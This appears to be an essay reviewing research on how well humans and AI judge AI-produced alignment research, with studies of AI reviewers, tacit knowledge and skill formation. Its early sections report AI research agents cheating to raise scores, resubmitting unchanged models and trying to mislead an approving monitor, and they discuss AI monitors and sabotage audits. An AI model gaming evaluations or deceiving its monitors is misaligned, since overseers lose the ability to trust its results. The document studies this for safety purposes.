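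This is modest evidence that experts know something about quality that a capable model doesn't work out on its own. Deciding what counts as good sourcing is a fuzzier task than raising a benchmark score, and human expertise helped with it. The experts set the criteria once, and the AI judge could then apply them any number of times, so a few good experts may be enough for this part of the work.

### Catching agents that cheat

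The agents in the April study cheated in ways that raised their PGR without improving supervision. On maths problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the teacher. On a coding task where the strong model was supposed to predict whether a program was right, an agent found that it could get the answer by running the program against some tests. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

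To see what is wrong with the maths trick, a person has to remember what the exercise is for. The teacher stands in for human supervisors, so a method that ignores the teacher can't show how people might supervise a stronger AI. The server that calculated the PGR could not take this into account. The example is simple, and a bright newcomer might well have noticed the problem. Anthropic concludes that people will need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers, but does not say how much experience the inspectors should have.

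By August, AI did most of the inspecting. One AI monitor read each method's code before training and rejected it if, for example, it used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. A second compared the code with the agent's written description. After each run, another monitor searched the agents' actions and reasoning for signs of cheating. Chen and colleagues report that it confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

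People had written the rules, hidden one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and set the file permissions that protected it. Much of the human contribution had therefore moved from catching cheating to making it difficult. The monitors found 39 cases but may have missed others, and the study doesn't compare them with experienced people searching the same records. The agents also weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating, and Chen and colleagues expect that a more determined agent could manipulate evaluations or tamper with the scoring.

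In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that 25 auditors of mixed experience did little better than chance at telling corrupted safety research from honest work. They think auditors with more safety research experience might do significantly better.

### Rejecting unsound results

People did much better when they knew the research question very well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

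The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other aimed to design a detector that warns when a model's input tables no longer resemble those it can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and web access.

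The agents handled the engineering by themselves, except for one software fault that the organisers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas resembled those the authors had started with. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections, and were confident in their verdicts.

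Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected most strongly to its reasoning. The agent had abandoned all six approaches it tried within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, then argued in its paper that the model's internal activity offered no usable signal. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few signals doesn't show that no signal works. David Africa, who graded the other paper, thought the experiments looked as if the agent had justified its choices afterwards. The traits it studied seemed hand-picked, one of its measures was possibly circular, and its training data was small and poorly justified. That agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

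The agents had access to a separate AI reviewer and several outside reviewing tools. Over many rounds of revision, the AI reviewer never recommended accepting these papers, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and its usual verdict was a weak rejection. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting their early drafts.

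The experts mostly added judgment about which objections were fatal to the paper, and that judgment is a large part of research taste. A researcher managing the agents might have told them on the second day to drop the approach, but this is a guess, because the experiment only brought the experts in at the end. The experiment also can't show how good the AI reviewer was, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

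The study has other weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues point out. It covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the test. To check whether the model or its software caused the failures, they gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software. It found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways, and spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. They plan to repeat the test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result may not hold for long.

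Before the results were known, the team asked twelve of its own collaborators to predict them. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would get a weak acceptance or better. Most correctly expected poor judgment to be the reason for failure, but nearly all also expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, which didn't happen. So people who know AI research well can be wrong about which parts of it AI will take over, and anyone planning a training programme relies on the same kind of forecast.

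A much larger study looked at reviews instead of papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected the published peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. They split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists in the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. A criticism was fully positive if it did well on all three. The scientists rated significance from 0 to 2, and only for correct criticisms.

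| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated person for each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated person for each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than any of the models, but the models' correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the best person overall. Each AI review was limited to five criticisms, which may have helped the models, since a person who writes nine will usually include some minor ones. The human reviewers were all specialists, yet the best and worst differed by 12 points, about the same as the gap between the best person and GPT-5.2, so the choice of specialist can matter as much as having one.

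People's criticisms were also more varied. Two AI reviewers of the same paper raised the same criticism in about 21% of possible pairings, against about 3% for two people. Three AI reviewers together raised fewer than half of people's criticisms, though they covered most of the same parts of the paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no person had raised, and experts judged most of those correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement people, not replace them. Most of the models' mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerating small problems. Training in a subfield is directly relevant to the first kind of mistake.

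The scientists did not always agree with one another. On 27 papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms independently. The two agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 86% of cases, but on its significance in only 60%. Even the first figure is less impressive than it looks, because most criticisms are correct and two people who call nearly everything correct will often agree by chance. If each did so 90% of the time without reading anything, they would agree in

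```
0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%
```

of cases. The researchers' preferred statistic, which adjusts for chance, still shows almost perfect agreement on correctness and only moderate agreement on significance. That is what one would expect if correctness is close to a crisp task and significance a fuzzy one. It also makes it difficult to say whether an AI reviewer's sense of significance is better or worse than a person's, since the only standard is the opinion of other people.

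### What AI reviewers miss

Planted errors avoid that difficulty because the researcher knows where they are. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten published psychology papers by altering or deleting passages. He then ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One of these was a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, without which a reader can't tell whether they left out unfavourable results.

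Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked, but no people took part in the test. His results still show why a trained reviewer's value depends on what AI has already done. A reviewer who caught half of the errors that AI misses would catch 14 or 15 of the 100 if she worked after GPT-5.5 alone, but only three or four if she worked after all the systems.

She would also have a lot to read, because GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, of which 71 matched planted errors. That leaves about 44 other comments per paper. Litvak didn't check how many of these were right, and some may point to real faults in the original papers. If reviewers have to sort through the comments by hand, much of their work will be throwing out false alarms, a skill this test doesn't measure. The papers were also all in one field, and nobody knows whether real errors resemble the planted ones.

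The seven omissions are the most interesting result for alignment, because reviewers most need to find the problems that an AI's report leaves out. They are also the clearest sign in these experiments of a gap that trained people might fill, though this is inferred from what AI missed, and no person was observed filling the gap.

### Trained judges and untrained ones

None of these experiments gave the same AI-written research to trained and untrained people and compared their verdicts. But studies of people judging AI answers suggest what might go wrong for either group.

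In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people checking answers from GPT-4, a much older model than today's, often deferred to it, even when they could research the claims online. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4 offered them guidance on how to check its claims. Shi and colleagues also found that crowd workers did worse with one kind of AI assistance on questions the AI got wrong.

Debate has produced better results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became more accurate after following a debate between AI systems, while AI judges didn't. The AI judges started with higher accuracy, probably because they already knew some of the answers, so they had less room to improve. Adding AI judges to a group of people didn't help significantly more than letting the people deliberate among themselves. These results favour keeping people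 as judges, but they provide little evidence about whether those people need training. People who were less confident beforehand gained more, which might suggest that debate helps novices most, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Experts can recognise an AI's error and still not correct it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which AI judges rate teaching videos and experts check the ratings. The researchers planted errors in some of the AI's ratings. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct rating, the experts agreed less with the wrong one 77% of the time. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, against 17% where it was right. A reviewer may have good reasons to leave her own rating alone, for instance because it already differed from the AI's. Still, a company that records only its experts' final scores could lose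 most of what they noticed.

There is also a limit to how much expertise adds. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions to problems in several fields, with the errors marked, so that researchers can test whether a judge finds them. AI models sometimes outperformed human experts, notably on a set of difficult medical questions. Some models were much better at telling that a solution was wrong than at identifying the error. Identifying the error matters more for an alignment judge, because a researcher who knows only that a study is flawed can't tell which other studies share the flaw.

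### What a fair test would involve

A fair test would give the same AI-produced alignment studies to several groups, with the same tools and the same time. One group would be experienced alignment researchers, another would be people who had recently finished a training programme, and a third would be good scientists from other fields. The AI reviewers would also work alone. What matters is the improvement each group makes on the AI reviewers' performance:

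```
value added = share of flaws found by person and AI together − share found by AI alone
```

Some of the studies would have to be sound, because otherwise a judge who rejected everything would get full marks, as the AI reviewer in the NeurIPS experiment might have done. Independent specialists would plant the flaws, including missing checks and assumptions that several studies share. The judges would have to name the flaw and say whether it was fatal. They would also have to decide whether to act on the result, because of what happened with the teaching videos.

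Such a test need not be very large. Suppose experienced researchers recognise a flaw half the time and newcomers 35% of the time. Each group would need to make about 170 judgments of flawed studies to give the test an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If each person reviewed eight flawed studies and eight sound ones, each group would need 21 people. At three hours a study, each group would spend about 1,000 hours, and at $150 an hour the experienced group would cost roughly $150,000. One person's judgments tend to resemble one another, so a careful design would use more people, but the test would still cost little compared with training the researchers.

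Comparing people who have trained with people who haven't doesn't quite measure the effect of training, because those who enter the field and stay may have had better judgment from the start. A fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and test everyone before the programme and some months after it. The difference in improvement between those who got a place and those who didn't would be a fair estimate of what the programme added.

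Judging work with planted flaws is still a crisper task than judging is in practice. One way to test fuzzier judgment is to ask questions that a later experiment will answer. For example, before Anthropic tried its agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, it could have asked experienced researchers, newcomers and AI models how likely the method was to work on that model. A series of such forecasts would show whether experience helps people tell which results will hold up elsewhere.

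For overall safety assessments, where no such answer arrives in time, researchers could build small models with known faults, mix them with sound ones, and give judges conflicting evidence about each. The judges would state the probability that each model was unsafe, and researchers could score them by the square of their error, with lower scores better. If a model turned out to be unsafe, a judge who had said 10% would score 0.81 and one who had said 40% would score 0.36, so confident mistakes would be penalised more heavily than cautious ones. The main doubt is whether skill with small models and planted faults would carry over to a model that was trying to pass the assessment.

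## How tacit knowledge and research judgment form

Nobody has run such tests on alignment researchers, so the best guide to what training can give them is older research on how experts in other fields acquire their skills. Experts have trouble putting some of their knowledge into words, and they are also wrong about some things they think they know.

### Copying a laser

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but can't fully write down, and it passes mainly through working together. Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle, for example, but couldn't explain how he kept his balance. He argued that people rely on the details of a skill while attending to something else, and that the details lose their meaning when people focus on them. Similarly, a researcher reading a model's transcripts may feel that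 an answer is evasive before she can point to anything wrong with it, and may lose that impression if she goes through the answer phrase by phrase.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how tacit knowledge spread among laboratories building the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or by hiring someone who had worked there. Four of the twelve useful links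 he traced involved a person moving between laboratories for a long period. Another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. Yet someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what the written instructions lacked. The laser needed a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. A circuit diagram shows that the capacitor connects to the top electrode, but it doesn't show how short the lead must be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the long lead would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have known to build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

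The people with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered either. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found that precision impossible to achieve. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both had complete success. Secrecy also played a part, since some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Better writing could have supplied some of the missing knowledge, but when one American laboratory decided to follow a very detailed published account, with scale drawings and part numbers, it still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

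Alignment know-how is probably a similar mixture of things that companies keep to themselves, things that nobody has bothered to write down and things that people don't know they know. But Collins chose lasers partly because success was easy to see. A laboratory that had missed something crucial found out when its laser didn't work. A team that copied another team's honesty test and missed something equally crucial might not notice, because the test would still produce a score.

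### Four skills in one job

"Research experience" can mean at least four skills, and the researcher in the first section who studied false claims of success needed all of them.

- Running experiments is getting the code, data and training runs to work, with the right controls.
- Knowing how models behave is having a sense of what a model will do when someone rewords a prompt or changes a reward. Anthropic's staff used it when they saw that a few odd code comments mattered.
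- Research taste is knowing what is worth pursuing or believing.
- Judging measures is telling whether a score, such as a 1% rate of false claims, tracks real safety.

A person can have one of these without the others. The AI agents in the NeurIPS experiment were good at running experiments but still wrote papers that experts firmly rejected. A trainee could likewise spend three years writing excellent code for other people's projects and still write papers that experts would reject.

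### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), worked out when a professional's instincts are reliable. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing where intuition fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was impressive. They expected to disagree and found that they mostly agreed. They adopted a definition of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. It develops under two conditions:

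1. The environment is regular enough that the cues people can notice really do go with what happens next.
2. People have had long practice in that environment, with feedback that is quick and clear.

*Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, reports that these conditions are now close to a consensus in the study of decision making. Nurses in a neonatal unit meet them, and could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet them, because if a reliable public clue existed, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters don't meet them either. One 15-year study found that experienced experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers.

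Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments that teach the wrong lesson. Their example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

People can't tell good intuitions from bad ones by how confident they feel. Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence fits together, so people become surer than they should be when they see a lot of weak, repetitive evidence, such as ten studies that share a mistaken assumption.

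Running experiments meets both conditions. A bug usually produces the same fault each time, and a researcher finds out within minutes or days whether her fix worked.

Model behavior is a fairly good subject for building intuition, because a researcher can read hundreds of transcripts a week and test a hunch about a prompt in an afternoon. But each new model can behave differently from the one before, so intuition formed on last year's models may be partly out of date without the researcher noticing.

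Research taste is hard to develop mainly because feedback is slow. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah (2021) points out that testing an idea properly often takes months, so researchers learn whether their taste was right only a few times a year. Feedback comes much sooner for small decisions, such as how to design tomorrow's experiment, than for large ones, such as which problem to work on for a year. A researcher can therefore develop good taste in experiments well before she develops good taste in problems.

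Researchers can learn some of the skill of judging measures by predicting whether a gain on one benchmark will carry over to another, then running the second benchmark. The researchers learned this way when the AI agents' best method for one prompt injection benchmark did almost nothing on a second. But the most important measures concern things nobody can check afterwards, such as a model's hidden aims.

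### Two hundred answers a year, or almost none

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher named Ana starts 200 training runs a year, predicts before each one whether it will succeed, and learns the answer within days. If she is right 70% of the time, she makes 140 correct predictions. The chance of doing that well by tossing a coin is less than one in ten million, so she and her employer know that her judgment is better than guessing. She can also study her 60 mistakes while she still remembers what she was thinking.

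Beth judges whether models are hiding their aims. She examines 20 models a year and clears all of them, but two are in fact hiding something. Suppose that each hidden aim has a 25% chance of coming to light within the year. The chance that neither does is

```
0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56%
```

In more than half of such years, Beth makes two serious mistakes and still appears to have a perfect record. Flagging models wouldn't necessarily teach her more. If the company retrains a flagged model until it passes her tests, she has helped produce the evidence that confirms her opinion, as the typhoid doctor did. The pass looks like a cure even if the model never had a hidden aim or still has one.

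Now suppose that Beth does eventually learn the truth about one model every two years. After ten years she has five answers. Someone tossing a coin would get at least four of the five right with probability

```
(5 + 1) / 32 ≈ 19%
```

so even a good record would say little about her skill. Ten years of this work might make her faster, more fluent and more persuasive without making her more accurate.

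Ana and Beth could be the same person, working on training in the morning and on safety in the afternoon. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skill at some tasks and not others fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule in most professions. It encourages overconfidence because professionals carry the confidence they earned on one task over to another where they have no real skill. The closest example to Beth's work is financial auditing. Auditors who are expert with hard data, such as the money that customers owe, may do much less well at spotting signs of fraud, when somebody may be trying to mislead them. The only source for the auditing example is a personal communication from another psychologist, so the evidence is thin, but it fits how badly people did at spotting sabotage in safety research.

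Years of practice should therefore teach researchers how current models behave and how to choose good experiments and run them well. With more time and a lot of help, they can probably also learn to choose good problems. But practice can't be relied on to teach them to tell by instinct when a model is hiding its aims. They could develop that instinct only by practising on models with planted aims, and it might not carry over to models with hidden aims that nobody planted.

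Where regularities are weak, simple formulas often do better than people, mainly because they are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat professionals in about half, matched them in nearly all the rest, and did worse in only eight. But building a formula requires many similar cases with known outcomes, and for hidden aims there are almost none.

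In Klein's premortem, a team about to commit to a plan imagines that the plan has failed disastrously, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. A company could do this with an overall safety assessment by asking its reviewers to assume that the model they are about to clear has turned out to be scheming. A reviewer might then write that all the studies in the assessment relied on the same theory. The procedure doesn't require good instincts about scheming, only enough knowledge of the research to think of ways it could be wrong.

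### How researchers teach taste

Researchers who want better taste mostly look for faster feedback than finished projects provide. Olah recommends listing research ideas, asking a respected mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and discussing the ones they disagree on. A trainee who did this with 20 ideas a month would get 240 scores a year, compared with perhaps three results from her own projects. Olah accepts that a mentor's score is worth less than trying the idea, but thinks the much larger number of scores makes up for this.

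His other exercises also provide more feedback. Researchers have far more ideas than they can try, but other people will eventually publish some of them, so researchers can compare the results with what they expected without doing the work themselves. He suggests interviewing other researchers about how they choose problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. He warns against waiting for the perfect problem before doing any research, because taste depends on knowing the work closely, which a newcomer can learn by helping on someone else's project.

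Mentored projects add feedback on decisions that never reach a published paper. Some mentors tell trainees to guess the mentor's answer before asking a question, then to restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words until both agree the restatement is right. When the guess is wrong, the trainee learns which consideration she missed. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei says that working closely with an extremely successful researcher helped him develop his taste, because such people aren't interested in small improvements. They are also busy, and he found them more willing to give him time if he worked with their students or staff.

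Trainees can also practise without a mentor. Before each experiment, they can write down the result they expect and how sure they are. They can also read a paper's question and method and predict the result before reading on. Then they can look for flaws. Even good papers contain some, but newcomers often assume that experienced authors had a good reason for every choice. Published papers are a biased sample because failed experiments mostly go unpublished. Someone who learned taste from papers alone would know what successful ideas look like but not how many similar ones had failed.

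All of this depends on the teacher having learned from real outcomes. A trainee who gets 240 scores from her mentor learns to predict her mentor, which is useful if the mentor's taste is good. Some researchers doubt that it usually is. Among the replies that Olah collected, Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors' criticism, and that his best work was work everyone had called useless. Another researcher advised students not to listen to their advisers. Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but suspects survivorship bias, since people who were wrong to ignore their mentors are less likely to be giving advice. He recommends asking where one's own research community has been wrong over the last few years, and stating the best case for a rival school.

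Mentors have had no more clear answers about hidden aims than their trainees have. They can still pass on useful habits, such as checking whether a dataset is complete, but they can also pass on untested shared opinions. This is another reason to train judges under different mentors.

Psychologists also pass on tacit knowledge by extracting it through careful interviews. The nurses who recognised infections couldn't at first explain how. Researchers working in Klein's tradition asked them about particular babies they had treated and gradually drew out a list of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then turned the list into a teaching programme for new nurses, which spread widely. Interviewers could do the same with alignment researchers who have investigated serious incidents, asking what first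 made them suspicious and what they checked next. This would work best for skills where people get clear feedback, whereas interviewing Beth would produce an accurate description of habits that may be no better than chance.

### Whether AI help weakens learning

Trainees now do much of this learning with an AI system that can supply the answer. Several experiments in 2026 tested Ord's worry that people who delegate tasks to AI learn less.

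The best-documented experiment is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which Anthropic supported. They recruited 52 people who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two Trio tasks as fast as possible, and a random half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. All participants then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

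The group without AI averaged 67% on the quiz, and the AI group averaged 50%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15%, so one of the figures is slightly off. The effect size was 0.738, meaning the gap was about three quarters of the typical spread in people's scores. If scores in both groups were roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. The study was small, so the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

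The widest gap was in finding and explaining errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls them mostly junior, and the group without AI did better at every experience level. Experienced people may therefore lose as much as beginners when AI helps them with something new to them.

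How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
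| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. The groups are small and people chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more eager to learn. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, an old model that people had to prompt for each answer. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which leave people less to think about. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that the agents raised productivity and harmed understanding.

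Other experiments have had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 26 students wrote programs without AI and 29 wrote them with it. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it. In a later quiz, 4% of those without AI and 41% of those with it couldn't recall any line. The students without AI spent about 50% longer on the work, so some of the difference may come from the extra time. Remembering a line of code is also very different from having good judgment.

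*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without help, before and after a stage in which they could ask for it. People asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The harm seems to come from help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

All of these experiments are short. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides evidence over years, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. It compares the traces that different practice styles leave in users' records. Among most users, a stronger trace of the style associated with AI went with slower growth in skill. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite contests. Among those who reached the university contest in the AI era, users whose practice had shifted further toward that style even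 tended to do better without AI. Nobody assigned the practice styles, so the users who reached the contests may have been people who would have improved anyway. The results are consistent with the same tool replacing practice for some people and adding to it for others.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody is in a position to know whether AI is eroding skill across whole professions. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies collect vast amounts of usage data, but it shows people applying skills they already have. An AI company could see its trainees' output rise every month without knowing whether they were learning.

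### Training people who will mostly supervise AI

These findings matter most for programmes that teach people to direct and judge AI research without doing much research of their own. AI help harmed debugging most, and debugging is close to what a reviewer does. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming* (2026), novices built an application, some with unrestricted use of AI. The experimenters then planted a fault in the code that fetched data, but the application still seemed to work under ideal conditions. The unrestricted group looked for the problem mainly in the visible buttons and menus. They didn't understand the data-fetching code, because the AI's version had worked the first time and they had never needed to. A reviewer who has only read finished AI reports may likewise check mainly the parts that are easy to see.

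Recognising a good answer is usually easier than finding it, which gives some reason for optimism. Kahneman and Klein note that other chess grandmasters couldn't always see what Kasparov saw, but could recognise that he was right once someone led them through it. But those players were grandmasters too, and in chess a bad move eventually loses the game. If an AI leads a reviewer through a persuasive but mistaken argument, the reviewer may never find out that it was wrong. People also become more passive and less watchful when an automatic system is in charge, so practice in supervising one could even teach inattention.

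No experiment has compared people who learned to judge research by doing it with people who learned only by reviewing it. The table of AI users suggests that mental effort matters more than who writes the code, since two people who let AI write everything and then questioned it scored highest. A supervisor's training could require similar effort by having her state what she expects before she sees the AI's result, explain why the method should work, and name the flaw that would worry her most. It should also include some research done without AI, mainly so that she makes errors and learns from them. If a twelve-month programme set aside three months' worth of work for this, and the work took half as long again, as it did for the students, the programme would be about six weeks longer. That is a modest delay unless the trainees are needed within the year.

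Trainees told to work without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The violations stopped only when the experimenters moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens. To find out whether its trainees can judge research unaided, a fellowship will have to test them under supervision, as elite programming contests do.

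## How fast lost or missing expertise can be rebuilt

If a company could train good scientists to judge alignment work in three months, it would have little reason to start early. Premise 4, that training must start before anyone knows how long the window will be, therefore depends on how long expertise takes to build. The harm from letting experts leave because AI seems about to replace them depends on this too. Nobody has yet had to rebuild a workforce of alignment researchers, so the best evidence comes from fields that lost their experts or suddenly needed many more.

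### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, partly disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They argued that designers have knowledge that no equation or diagram contains. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the present one, that knowledge would disappear with its holders. Anyone who started again would have to rediscover some of it instead of simply copying earlier work.

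Their evidence was the history of how countries developed nuclear weapons and the recollections of weapons designers. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, at first expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. If physicists this well informed could misjudge how much know-how a job required, confident claims that alignment experts could be produced on demand deserve some suspicion.

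The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, although spies had given it a detailed description of an American design. Soviet scientists also had to build reactors and make plutonium, so the delay doesn't show how long they took to learn to design a bomb. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. That counts against the argument that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if design know-how were lost, though the participants were already trained physicists and never had to build the bomb.

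How much a field loses also depends on how much of its experts' know-how can be written down. A laboratory can save that part by recording it before the experts leave. For example, someone could have added the length of the capacitor's lead to the laser diagram. Know-how that can't be written down is passed on only if new researchers overlap with the experts.

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so its laboratories have had to teach weapons science without the tests that used to settle disagreements. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes how the scientists who stayed turned to simulated testing and tried to train successors to maintain the weapons. Even a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team that was no longer sure the weapon would work. The scientists had to devise indirect experiments, such as laser fusion, and reinterpret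 test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades.

The uninvention argument mainly depends on no new generation learning from the old, and that condition didn't hold at the laboratories, which kept their staff and went on recruiting. It is still hard to check how good the new generation is, because the laboratories can't run the decisive test. Alignment judges are in a similar position. The old test data suggest that one inexpensive precaution is to keep records of real failures, such as the transcripts from July 2026, in a usable form, because they may be valuable to people who join the field years later.

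Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. Rebuilding a field would likewise take more than skilled people. A disbanded alignment team at a company, for example, would also have to regain access to unreleased models and influence over decisions.

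### German universities after 1933

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how research output changed when university departments lost scientists and when they lost facilities. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, mainly because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome, and some departments lost many while others lost none. Allied bombing later damaged some departments' facilities much more than others'. Strong departments attract good scientists, so simply comparing them with weak ones doesn't show what the scientists contribute. The dismissals and bombing avoid this problem because they had little to do with a department's prospects.

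Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not persist. If output was roughly normally distributed across departments, a median department would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing a tenth of its scientists, and to about the 48th after losing a tenth of its facilities. Losing outstanding scientists reduced output the most.

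The persistence of these effects is more striking than their size, which is modest for a 10% loss. A department that has lost its best people may struggle to recognise and attract good replacements, so it can fill its posts without regaining its quality. A company that dismissed its alignment team and later hired the same number of people could have the same problem.

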